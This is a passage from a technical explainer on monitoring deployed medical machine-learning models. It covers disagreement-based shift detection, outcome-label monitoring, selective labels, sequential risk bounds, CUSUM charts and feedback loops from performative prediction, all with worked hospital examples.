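The paper's guarantees are for an ideal version of D3M, which searches all the alternatives that do about as well as the deployed model on the old data. They cover two-class problems in which the cases are independent and the rule for correct answers stays the same. If no alternative disagrees with the model more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most:

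α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d))

Here α is the accepted rate of false alarms, n is the number of training cases, ε₀ is a safety margin on the training error, and d measures how many different patterns this type of model can represent. The second term is small only if nε₀² is much larger than d. With a margin of 0.05, n must be well over 400 times d. That much training data is feasible for a simple model but not for most large networks, where d can be in the millions.

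The number of new cases needed to detect a harmful shift grows in proportion to 1 / (ξ − 2ε_f)², where ε_f is the model's error rate on the old data and ξ is the largest increase in disagreement for any one alternative. If the model is wrong on 5% of old cases, ξ must exceed 10 percentage points for the formula to apply, and halving the excess quadruples the number of cases needed.

The guarantees concern disagreement, which has a weaker link to error. If the deployed model's error rate has risen, some alternative must disagree with it more, provided that this type of model can represent the correct rule, because the correct rule is then one of the alternatives. But disagreement can also rise when error doesn't, since the deployed model may be the one that is right. According to the paper, more disagreement does imply more error if the increase is at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on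 the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the model's error. But a step in the same proof shows that the rate of disagreement between two fixed models can't change by more than κ, so this condition can never be met. A harmless shift that makes the alternatives disagree could therefore still set off an alarm.

### How D3M performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to do worse. The first contains heart disease records, with two groups of patients for training and two others for testing. The second, CIFAR-10.1, is a set of new photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10. The third, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph node tissue, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. The table shows how often four methods detected the shift with 10 and with 50 new cases, at an accepted false-alarm rate of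 10%.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests, as in Rabanser and colleagues | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

With so few cases, the output tests that did best in 2018 detected the shift in CIFAR-10.1 hardly more often than chance. D3M performed about as well as Detectron overall and needed much less computation after deployment. With 200 cases, D3M detected each of the three shifts at least 99% of the time.

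These figures probably overstate D3M's performance. The researchers chose its settings partly based on how well D3M detected the harmful shifts, which a hospital could not do before a shift had occurred. They also repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% and averaged only those. A hospital could do something similar by checking the false-alarm rate on spare reference data before relying on the monitor. Results varied a lot even among the selected runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease with 50 cases.

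The researchers also tested D3M on the hospital records in which accuracy fell when the patients' ages changed but hardly moved over the years. The records cover more than 200,000 patients, with about 900 features each. In the age test, the researchers gradually replaced the younger test patients with people over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Every method detected this shift, so the test is little help in comparing them. The comparison over the years was harder, because a good monitor should have raised no alarms. D3M raised few, and fewer than the other methods.

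## Watching the outcomes

Output monitors can miss a model that is confidently wrong, and concept drift can leave the inputs, activations and outputs unchanged. Outcomes can reveal both failures because they show directly whether an answer was right. However, they arrive late and cost money to collect, and many patients' outcomes are never recorded.

### Late labels and automatic labels

A monitor that depends on outcomes can't raise an alarm before they arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls by more than 5%. When labels arrived immediately, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, no alarm came before the simulation ended.

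A language model can provide labels sooner and more cheaply by extracting them from radiologists' reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that does this, compares the extracted diagnoses with the classifier's predictions at several sites, and sends disagreements to staff to check. The review also warns that such labels are a new source of error.

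The labels' error rate can drift too. As in the toy hospital, random mistakes in the labels raise the classifier's measured error. If the classifier is wrong on 9% of images and the automatic labels are wrong on 5%, independently of the classifier, the measured error is 13.1%. If the radiologists adopt a new report template and the labels' error rate rises to 10%, the measured error rises to 17.2%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

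The hospital can detect this by having doctors check some of the labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method that predicts which labels an expert would correct and uses those predictions to guide the review. In experiments on fixed datasets, the method typically needed substantially fewer checks than comparable methods to reach the same precision.

### Outcomes that nobody records

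Outcomes are *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which of them anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can know whether the defendant would have missed court. In the chest X-ray example, patients with low scores seldom get an ultrasound, so the hospital sees most of the model's false alarms but few of the heart problems the model misses.

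Cases with recorded outcomes can give a very misleading picture of the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that detect blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Doctors confirm a blockage by catheterization (passing a thin tube into the arteries). They trained three models on catheterized patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass, and the AUROC among catheterized patients was 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had no catheterization or stress test, the same scores predicted death and other serious heart events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A hospital that checked only catheterized patients would have concluded that the models worked.

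Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal ECG usually goes for catheterization only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and the model wrongly learns this as a general rule.

The two AUROCs are for different outcomes, which may explain part of the gap. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and outcome, while a model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. The choice of outcome alone can't explain that difference.

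Selective labels can also make a good model look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated models that advise doctors to skip blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, results arrive only for cases where the model was unsure. The AUROC on those cases was up to 20% lower than the true AUROC, which might lead a hospital to switch off a useful model.

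One remedy is to withhold some of the model's advice at random. Suppose doctors order 10,000 tests. The model advises skipping 6,000 of them and would predict 2% of those results incorrectly (120 errors). It predicts 25% of the other 4,000 incorrectly (1,000 errors), so its true error rate is 11.2%. If doctors always follow the advice, the hospital has results for only the 4,000 tests and measures an error rate of 25%. If the software withholds 5% of the advice to skip, doctors run 300 of the 6,000 tests and find about 6 errors. Each of these 300 tests represents 20 of the 6,000, so the 6 errors count as 120 and the estimate returns to 11.2%. The drawback is that most of the 300 extra tests were unnecessary.

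This works because the hospital knows exactly how likely each result was to be recorded. It could instead estimate how often doctors ignore the advice, but that probably depends on things about the patient that nobody writes down. For the X-ray classifier, withholding flags could hurt patients, so the hospital would do better to scan a small random share of unflagged patients.

For some outcomes, even a random sample is impossible. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which recoveries anyone can observe. For the remaining patients, it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened. (Treatment that follows a model's output can also change the outcome itself.)

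### A failing group behind a stable average

A hospital that has every outcome can still miss a failure if it looks only at the overall error rate. Suppose it has the correct diagnosis for each of 1,000 images in each window, 900 of standing patients and 100 taken at the bedside.

| | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Standing patients (900) | 81 (9%) | 63 (7%) |
| Bedside patients (100) | 9 (9%) | 27 (27%) |
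| All patients (1,000) | 90 (9%) | 90 (9%) |

The error rate among bedside patients has tripled, but a small improvement in the larger group leaves the overall rate unchanged. To notice this, the hospital would have to calculate the error rate separately for each group it cares about. With only 100 bedside patients, it could easily detect a rise to 27%, but not a rise to 12%, because chance alone often moves the rate by 3 points.

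Selective labels make comparisons between groups harder. If doctors order fewer scans for one group, more missed cases in that group stay hidden, and the model can appear to work well for them. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends thorough subgroup analysis, but points out that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

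### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A hospital that receives labels every day will want to test for a rise in error every day. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the hospital runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the hospital runs ten evenly spaced tests, each on all the cases collected so far, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. If it keeps testing indefinitely, it will eventually get a false alarm.

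Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated data whose average never changed. They recalculated an ordinary lower bound as cases arrived, up to 1,000, and the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed the intended 10%. They also tried making each test stricter so that the error probabilities of all the tests added up to 10%. This prevented the false alarms but made real changes harder to detect, because it does not account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

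### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a method that allows a hospital to check as often as it likes. It has five steps:

1. Choose a *loss*, a number between 0 and 1 for each case. The simplest is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* is the expected loss, which for this choice is the error rate.
2. Calculate the average loss on labelled reference cases and add a margin for chance. This gives an upper bound U₀ on the reference risk.
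3. Choose the tolerated rise ε, such as 3 percentage points.
4. With each new label, update the average loss since monitoring began, and subtract a margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. This gives a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, the average risk up to case t.
5. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U₀ + ε.

The lower bound in step 4 has to hold at every moment, which an ordinary confidence bound does not. The hospital can get such a bound by imagining a gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 12%, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The hospital can therefore reject the claim if the money reaches that amount. The lower bound is the highest rate for which the hospital can reject the claim that the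 error rate is at most that high. Such betting bounds assume a constant error rate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound when the rate may drift.

If U₀ can fail with probability δ_S and Lₜ with probability δ_T, the method guarantees:

P(a false alarm ever occurs) ≤ δ_S + δ_T

An alarm is false here if it is raised when the running risk has never exceeded the reference risk by more than ε. The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but no assumption about how the data change. Labels can arrive late and in batches, but the labelled cases must represent the cases the hospital cares about, so selective labels would invalidate the result.

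In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, shifted or scribbled over. The alarm was set to tolerate a 10% rise in error. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered it, although they look the least damaged to a person. In another experiment, on photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently harmed performance enough to trigger an alarm.

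The margins make the method slow to detect small rises. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ_S) / 2n) on the reference risk. With n = 1,000 reference labels and δ_S = 5%, that is 3.9 points. If the reference error is 9% and the tolerated rise is 3 points, the lower bound has to pass 15.9% to trigger an alarm. The error could settle at 15%, well above the intended limit of 12%, and probably never trigger one. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses are tighter. In one of the simulations, the margin was about 2.5 points for 1,000 reference cases.

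A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate jumps to 20% after 1,000 cases at 9%. Ignoring the margins, the running average reaches 12% after another 375 cases, but it would take 3,750 if there had been 10,000 good cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The hospital then no longer has a limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm, only on how often false alarms occur on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for the same problem, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in loss.

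### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

True labels are scarce, but another model can label as many cases as the hospital likes. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the two. For each batch, they calculate the loss against the model-made labels on many unlabelled cases, then correct it using a few cases that have both kinds of label:

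estimated risk = η × (average loss on unlabelled cases, using model-made labels) + (average loss on labelled cases, using true labels) − η × (average loss on labelled cases, using model-made labels)

Suppose η is 1 and the classifier disagrees with the model-made labels on 14% of 1,500 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 X-rays with true diagnoses, it disagrees with the model-made labels on 13% but is wrong on only 10%. The model-made labels therefore overstate the error by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 14 − 3 = 11%.

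The average of many such estimates equals the true risk even if the model-made labels are poor, because the second and third terms cancel the labels' bias. If the labels are good, the estimate also varies less from sample to sample. For example, if the 100 X-rays happen to be unusually easy, the error count on them is lower with both kinds of label, so the difference between the two counts hardly changes.

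The factor η controls how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels. Zhang and colleagues set it from recent data, so that it falls toward 0 when those labels carry little information about the true loss. They then apply the same alarm rule as before to the estimate, with the same kind of guarantee against false alarms. The cases with true labels must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so the method does not solve the problem of selective labels.

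Each step in the experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, so the number of steps a method took to raise the alarm is also the number of true labels it used.

| Task | Harm begins | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

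The savings are modest, at 40 of 800 true labels in the first task and 30 of 530 in the second. The delay between the start of the harm and the alarm fell by 20% and 12%, respectively. Better labels from GPT-4.1 helped more in the second task, where the alarm came after about 450 steps. This saved 80 true labels but required roughly 7,000 model-made ones, which is worthwhile if a doctor has to supply the true labels, but less so if they are cheap.

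The monitored model can also label its own cases. Counting errors would then find none, because the labels would always match the model's predictions, so Zhang and colleagues used a squared loss that depends on the model's confidence. On the photographs, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

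### Models that adapt while in use

Some models keep adjusting their weights on new, unlabelled cases after release, which is known as *test-time adaptation*. This can keep a model accurate for longer as the data change, but it can also ruin the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended sequential risk monitoring to such models and removed the need for new labels.

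Their monitor counts the cases in which the model's confidence is below a threshold. For the error rate, the main bound amounts to:

error rate ≥ (share of new cases that are uncertain) − (share of reference cases that were uncertain but right)

If 25% of new cases are uncertain, and 5% of reference cases were uncertain but right, the error rate on new cases is at least 20%. This assumes that the share of new cases that are uncertain but right exceeds 5% by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. Adaptation can change the model's overall confidence, so after each update the monitor resets the confidence threshold using the old labelled cases.

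The alarm went off within 25 steps on photographs with heavy noise, for each of the four adaptation methods tested. It did not go off on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also made a model adapt so fast that it ended up giving every photograph the same label, and the monitor detected this shortly afterward.

The assumption held in most of their tests, but checking it requires labels, which the method is meant to work without. The assumption failed throughout for a non-adapting model given heavily distorted photographs. Zhang and colleagues tried this monitor on their noisy photographs, also with a non-adapting model, and it never raised an alarm.

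### Cumulative-sum charts and calibration

Hospitals monitored outcomes long before they had machine learning models. The *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart*, which *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* traces to Page in 1954, has spread from factories to surgery and the care of newborns. It compares a normal error rate θ₀ with a harmful one θ₁. The score C starts at 0 and changes with each labelled case:

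Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)

After each answer, the score changes by W, which is ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the answer is wrong and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if it is right. With error rates of θ₀ = 9% and θ₁ = 12%, each wrong answer adds 0.288 and each right one subtracts 0.034. Because the score can't fall below 0, a long period of good performance doesn't delay the alarm as it does with a running average.

The hospital raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. By a standard approximation, a limit of 3 would give a false alarm about every 4,000 labels and detect a rise to 12% after about 430 labels. A limit of 4 would give a false alarm about every 12,000 labels but take about 620 to detect the same rise. The chart needs an accurate value for the normal error rate, and it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* compares each surgical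 result with the risk expected for that patient, so that a run of very sick patients doesn't look like bad surgery.

Outcomes can also show whether a model's probabilities are still calibrated. Corbin and colleagues sort predictions into five equal ranges and compare the average prediction in each range with how often the outcome occurred. If 100 patients have a score of 0.8 but only 60 have enlarged hearts, the model is overconfident for that group.

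To include calibration in sequential risk monitoring, the hospital can use the *Brier score* as its loss. For a yes/no diagnosis, this is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. In the example, it averages 0.16 if 80 of the 100 patients have enlarged hearts and 0.28 if only 60 do. The Brier score also rises when the model gets worse at separating sick from healthy patients, so a rise doesn't prove that calibration is the problem.

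Selective labels can distort calibration without changing sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a hospital records all of its sick patients but only half of the healthy ones. If 20 of 100 patients with a score of 0.2 are sick, the records show 20 sick patients among 60, or 33%, so a perfectly calibrated model seems to underestimate risk. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same because sensitivity is calculated only from sick patients and specificity only from healthy ones.

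### How many labels an audit needs

The simplest protection against selective labels is a regular audit in which doctors diagnose a random sample of all cases, including those the model did not flag. The doctors should not see the model's scores, which could influence their judgment.

Suppose the hospital knows from long experience that the error rate is 9%, and wants an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12% and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The required number of labels is:

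n = [(1.645 × √(0.09 × 0.91) + 0.842 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) / 0.03]² ≈ 620

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 620 labels, the hospital would expect 56 errors normally and 74 after the rise, and it would raise an alarm at 68 or more errors. At 20 diagnoses a day, one audit takes a month, and monthly audits would give a false alarm about once every 20 months.

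If the hospital doesn't know the normal error rate and has to estimate it from an equally large sample, it needs about 1,290 labels in each window. Detecting a rise to 10% instead of 12% takes about 5,200 labels, even if the hospital knows the normal rate. A group that makes up a tenth of patients supplies only 62 of the 620 cases, so to detect a rise to 12% within that group, the hospital would have to audit 6,200 patients or sample the group separately.

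When errors are rare, most labels in a random sample only confirm that the model was right. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) describes sampling more heavily where errors are likely and giving those cases less weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of cases, and 90% of its errors are among the 5% of cases with the lowest confidence. Sampling these cases and the rest separately, each at the best rate, would match the precision of a random sample with about a quarter of the labels. The gain would be smaller for the X-ray classifier if its errors were less concentrated. If its error rate were 36% among the least confident tenth of images and 6% among the rest, the hospital would save only about 16% of the labels.

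## When the model's own use changes the data

An audit compares a prediction with what later happened to the patient. The comparison can mislead if the prediction affected what happened. When a model warns of a heart attack and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

A *feedback loop* is a process in which a model's outputs change the data or outcomes that people later use to judge or retrain it. There are four kinds, and they can occur together:

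- A prediction can prevent the event, as with the heart attack.
- A prediction can bring the event about, as when a bank charges a risky customer more interest and the customer then can't pay.
- Decisions based on the model can determine which data anyone collects. Selective labels are one result.
- Developers can retrain the model on data it has already shaped, which passes any of these effects on to the next version.

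### A useful model that appears to fail

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict a complication. Of 1,000 patients, 120 would develop it without treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 100 of those 120. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, and treatment prevents 60 of the 100 complications.

| | Nobody sees the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
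| Patients flagged | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Complications in the high-risk group of 200 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Complications among the other 800 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 50% | 20% | No flags |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% | 0% |

Treatment halves the number of complications, from 120 to 60, yet the model looks worse. Only 40 of its 200 flags now precede a complication, and it flags only 40 of the 60 patients who have one. The AUROC of the flags falls from 0.86 to 0.75.

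If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version predicts a 20% risk for patients in the high-risk group. With a threshold of 25%, it stops flagging them, doctors stop treating them, and the 60 complications that treatment had prevented now occur. The next set of records shows a 50% risk again, so a model retrained on those records would flag these patients again.

This assumes that the new version is trained only on the latest records, with no information about who received treatment. Adding treatment as an input would not be enough, because the records contain no untreated high-risk patients for comparison. Leaving out the treated patients would remove the whole high-risk group from the training data. Records from before the model's deployment would help, provided the disease hasn't changed since.

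### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe these loops mathematically. Let θ be the model's weights, Z a case (its inputs and outcome), and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's loss on that case. Machine learning theory usually assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it gives rise to:

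PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Retraining chooses the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its use produces returns the same model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how a retrained model usually changes the data again, so that it soon needs retraining too.

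Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example that works equally well as a simplified loan model. Suppose a bank has two groups of customers of equal size. Without the model, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 percentage points to the actual default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2.

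The first model predicts that 70% of the risky group will default, and 74% do. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After more rounds of retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 75%. Because they now match, a calibration monitor would not detect a problem, even though the bank's use of the model causes 5 percentage points of the group's default rate.

The stable model also doesn't have the lowest performative risk. A model that predicts 83% for the risky group and 17% for the safe one has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). Its predictions are too extreme, but they push the actual default rates to 77% and 23%, and defaults are easier to predict when the rates are further from 50%. A low performative risk is therefore not evidence that the model benefits anyone.

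Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data. The hospital example does not meet the last condition. If the predicted risk falls from 26% to 24%, all 200 high-risk patients lose their treatment, and retraining goes back and forth forever.

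Newer work relaxes the condition on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm that learns case by case converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach stability while deploying few new versions, since deploying a model often costs far more than collecting data. It defines stability for a mixture of models from which the developer picks one at random. The mixture is stable if no other model would have had a lower loss on the resulting data.

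In the hospital example, a stable mixture would contain two models that both predict a risk of about 25%, one just above the threshold and one just below it. If the hospital used the model above the threshold five times out of six, the average risk in the records would be 25%, as predicted. But one time in six, the high-risk patients would get no treatment, so the mixture is worse for them than always using the original model.

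### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can appear to perform better while doing more harm if its predictions bring about the events they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example involving radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, a hospital decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longer. The model predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner. But these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

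Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second. The policy has caused 20 more deaths within six months, and the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates now differ more.

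Whether a rise in AUROC is good news depends on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and now treat one group:

| Predicted event | Treatment before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, and doctors treat patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
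| Bad, and doctors treat patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, and doctors treat patients likely to have it | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, and doctors treat patients likely to have it | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The complication model belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that nothing else affects their outcomes. Hospitals also seldom treated everyone or no one before using the model, so the table is a guide to what might be happening and can't replace a study of patients' outcomes. But in the paper's simulations, harmful models with a rising AUROC appeared under ordinary conditions, including when treatment helped both groups by similar amounts.

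Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if its use left each group's treatment unchanged or changed it only for groups in which treatment has no effect. The complication model predicts a risk of 50%, and the rate after treatment is 20%, so its loss of calibration is a sign that treatment works.

This complicates the evidence on models already in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a poor result like the Epic Sepsis Model's in its independent validation could also arise if doctors acted on the alerts and prevented some of the cases, but they don't show that this happened.

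### Retraining in simulated hospitals

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors therefore switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death in the new data, they changed the recorded outcome to death and then updated the model.

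The simulation set the first model's threshold to wrongly flag 20% of survivors and reset it after each update to keep that rate, but the rate on untouched test data kept rising over 50 updates. The AUROC stayed about the same, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while its threshold moved toward healthier ones. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Precision would have been even more misleading, because every patient the model flags in this simulation dies, so measured precision is 100%.

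Yearly updates beat never updating the model when there was no feedback loop, but did worse when there was one. Retraining on only the past year's data, which an earlier study had recommended after a change of record system, was among the worst options because it discards the older, unaffected records. The simulation assumes an extreme case in which doctors follow every wrong prediction and every such patient dies. The rise was much smaller when the simulated doctors were more skeptical.

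Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, assumed instead that warnings save lives, and ran simulations on the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, they split the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and relabeled some of its correctly predicted deaths in the next period as survivals. They then retrained the model and set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. The version published in 2023 gives a range of 9% to 39% for the specificity loss, according to HealthDay (2023).

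This loss is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes. The simulation also assumes that staff neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as low-risk and that those patients die, which may explain part of the loss. If 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' data, then for every 1,000 patients the warnings prevent four or five deaths and neglect causes about four. The neglected patients have low scores, so the model has to flag many more patients to keep catching 90% of deaths.

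Vaid and colleagues also tested whether the successful use of one model can worsen another's performance. Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent it also changes the data for a model that predicts death. Of 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of these deaths became survivals in the data, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. This could happen even if the hospital had never deployed the second model before. Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients had been affected, or excluding them, but neither noticeably restored performance at the higher rates of intervention.

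Loops can also arise when a model's outputs become training data directly, as when people post generated text and images online. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that retraining on such data can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. Suppose 60% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women. A model that labels every cook of unclear gender as a woman raises that share in the next training set. If it labels only 60% of them as women, the share stays the same. The paper proves that loops are more stable when a model's outputs keep the proportions of its training data, and supports this with experiments on images and text.

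### Loops in deployed models

In a simulation, the researchers decide how often a warning changes an outcome. In a working hospital, someone has to measure it.

Scotland's health service has a model, SPARRA, that predicts which people will need emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version, whose developers had to consider that family doctors could already see scores from the third. If the doctors had used those scores to keep people out of hospital, the newer records would understate those people's risk. This is the same problem as in the complication example, but for SPARRA it is a concern about the deployment, not a measured effect.

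*Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The models, features and thresholds stayed the same, so model updates can't explain any change in performance. Keeping them fixed doesn't by itself show whether a change came from doctors acting on the predictions or from changes in the patients.

Some loops are probably weak. A warning can distort the records of deaths only if it changes who dies, and the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many AI early-warning systems fail to affect mortality, though only a handful of randomized trials provide rigorous evidence. Even Vaid and colleagues' lowest setting, in which 5% of correct warnings prevent a death, may be too high for some systems.

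### Telling a loop from concept drift

In the complication example, the patients and the flags are the same as before, and only the outcomes make the model look worse. Concept drift can produce the same pattern. Suppose the disease has become milder, so that only 40 of the 200 flagged patients would have a complication even without treatment, and treatment no longer helps. The hospital's records would again show 200 flags and 40 complications. The hospital should keep using the model if treatment is preventing complications, but if the disease has become milder in this way, it is treating 200 people without helping them.

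Reading the signals together therefore makes a change in the patient mix a less likely explanation, but it can't distinguish between these two. Adam and colleagues point out that ordinary drift detectors are of limited use when the drift agrees with the model's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists a method called CB-PDD, meant to tell drift caused by the model from drift with an outside cause. A hospital can also collect more information in three ways.

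The cheapest check is to log what doctors did after each flag. If they ignored the flags, the model can't have prevented the complications. If treatment became much more common just as complications fell, a feedback loop is likely. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary of Vaid and colleagues' study, also calls for hospitals to track the people affected by predictions. Logging takes staff time and adds to the private data the hospital holds. It also can't prove what caused the drop in complications, because the hospital could have introduced a new drug or changed its staffing in the same month.

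Randomly withholding some flags gives much stronger evidence. If the hospital hides the flags of 20 high-risk patients and they get no treatment, about 10 will have a complication if the model is still right, but only about 4 if the disease has become milder. If the hospital takes 8 or more complications as a sign that the model still works, it will recognize a working model 87% of the time and will wrongly conclude that the model works 3% of the time when the disease has become milder.

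Withholding flags in this way would lead to about six preventable complications, and the number rises steeply if the hospital wants to detect smaller changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in untreated risk from 50% to 40%, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital would need to withhold about 150 flags. Up to 45 of those patients would have a complication that treatment could have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept that for an effective treatment. Withholding flags is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the treatment helps, or for patients so close to the threshold that doctors would disagree about them. Adam and colleagues expect clinics to reject randomization altogether, because doctors would lose trust in a model that gave two similar patients different answers.

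Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which some caregivers get access to the model and others don't. Comparing the two groups' patients shows whether using the model improves outcomes. But some patients go without a model that may help them, and a trial at launch can't detect drift two years later.

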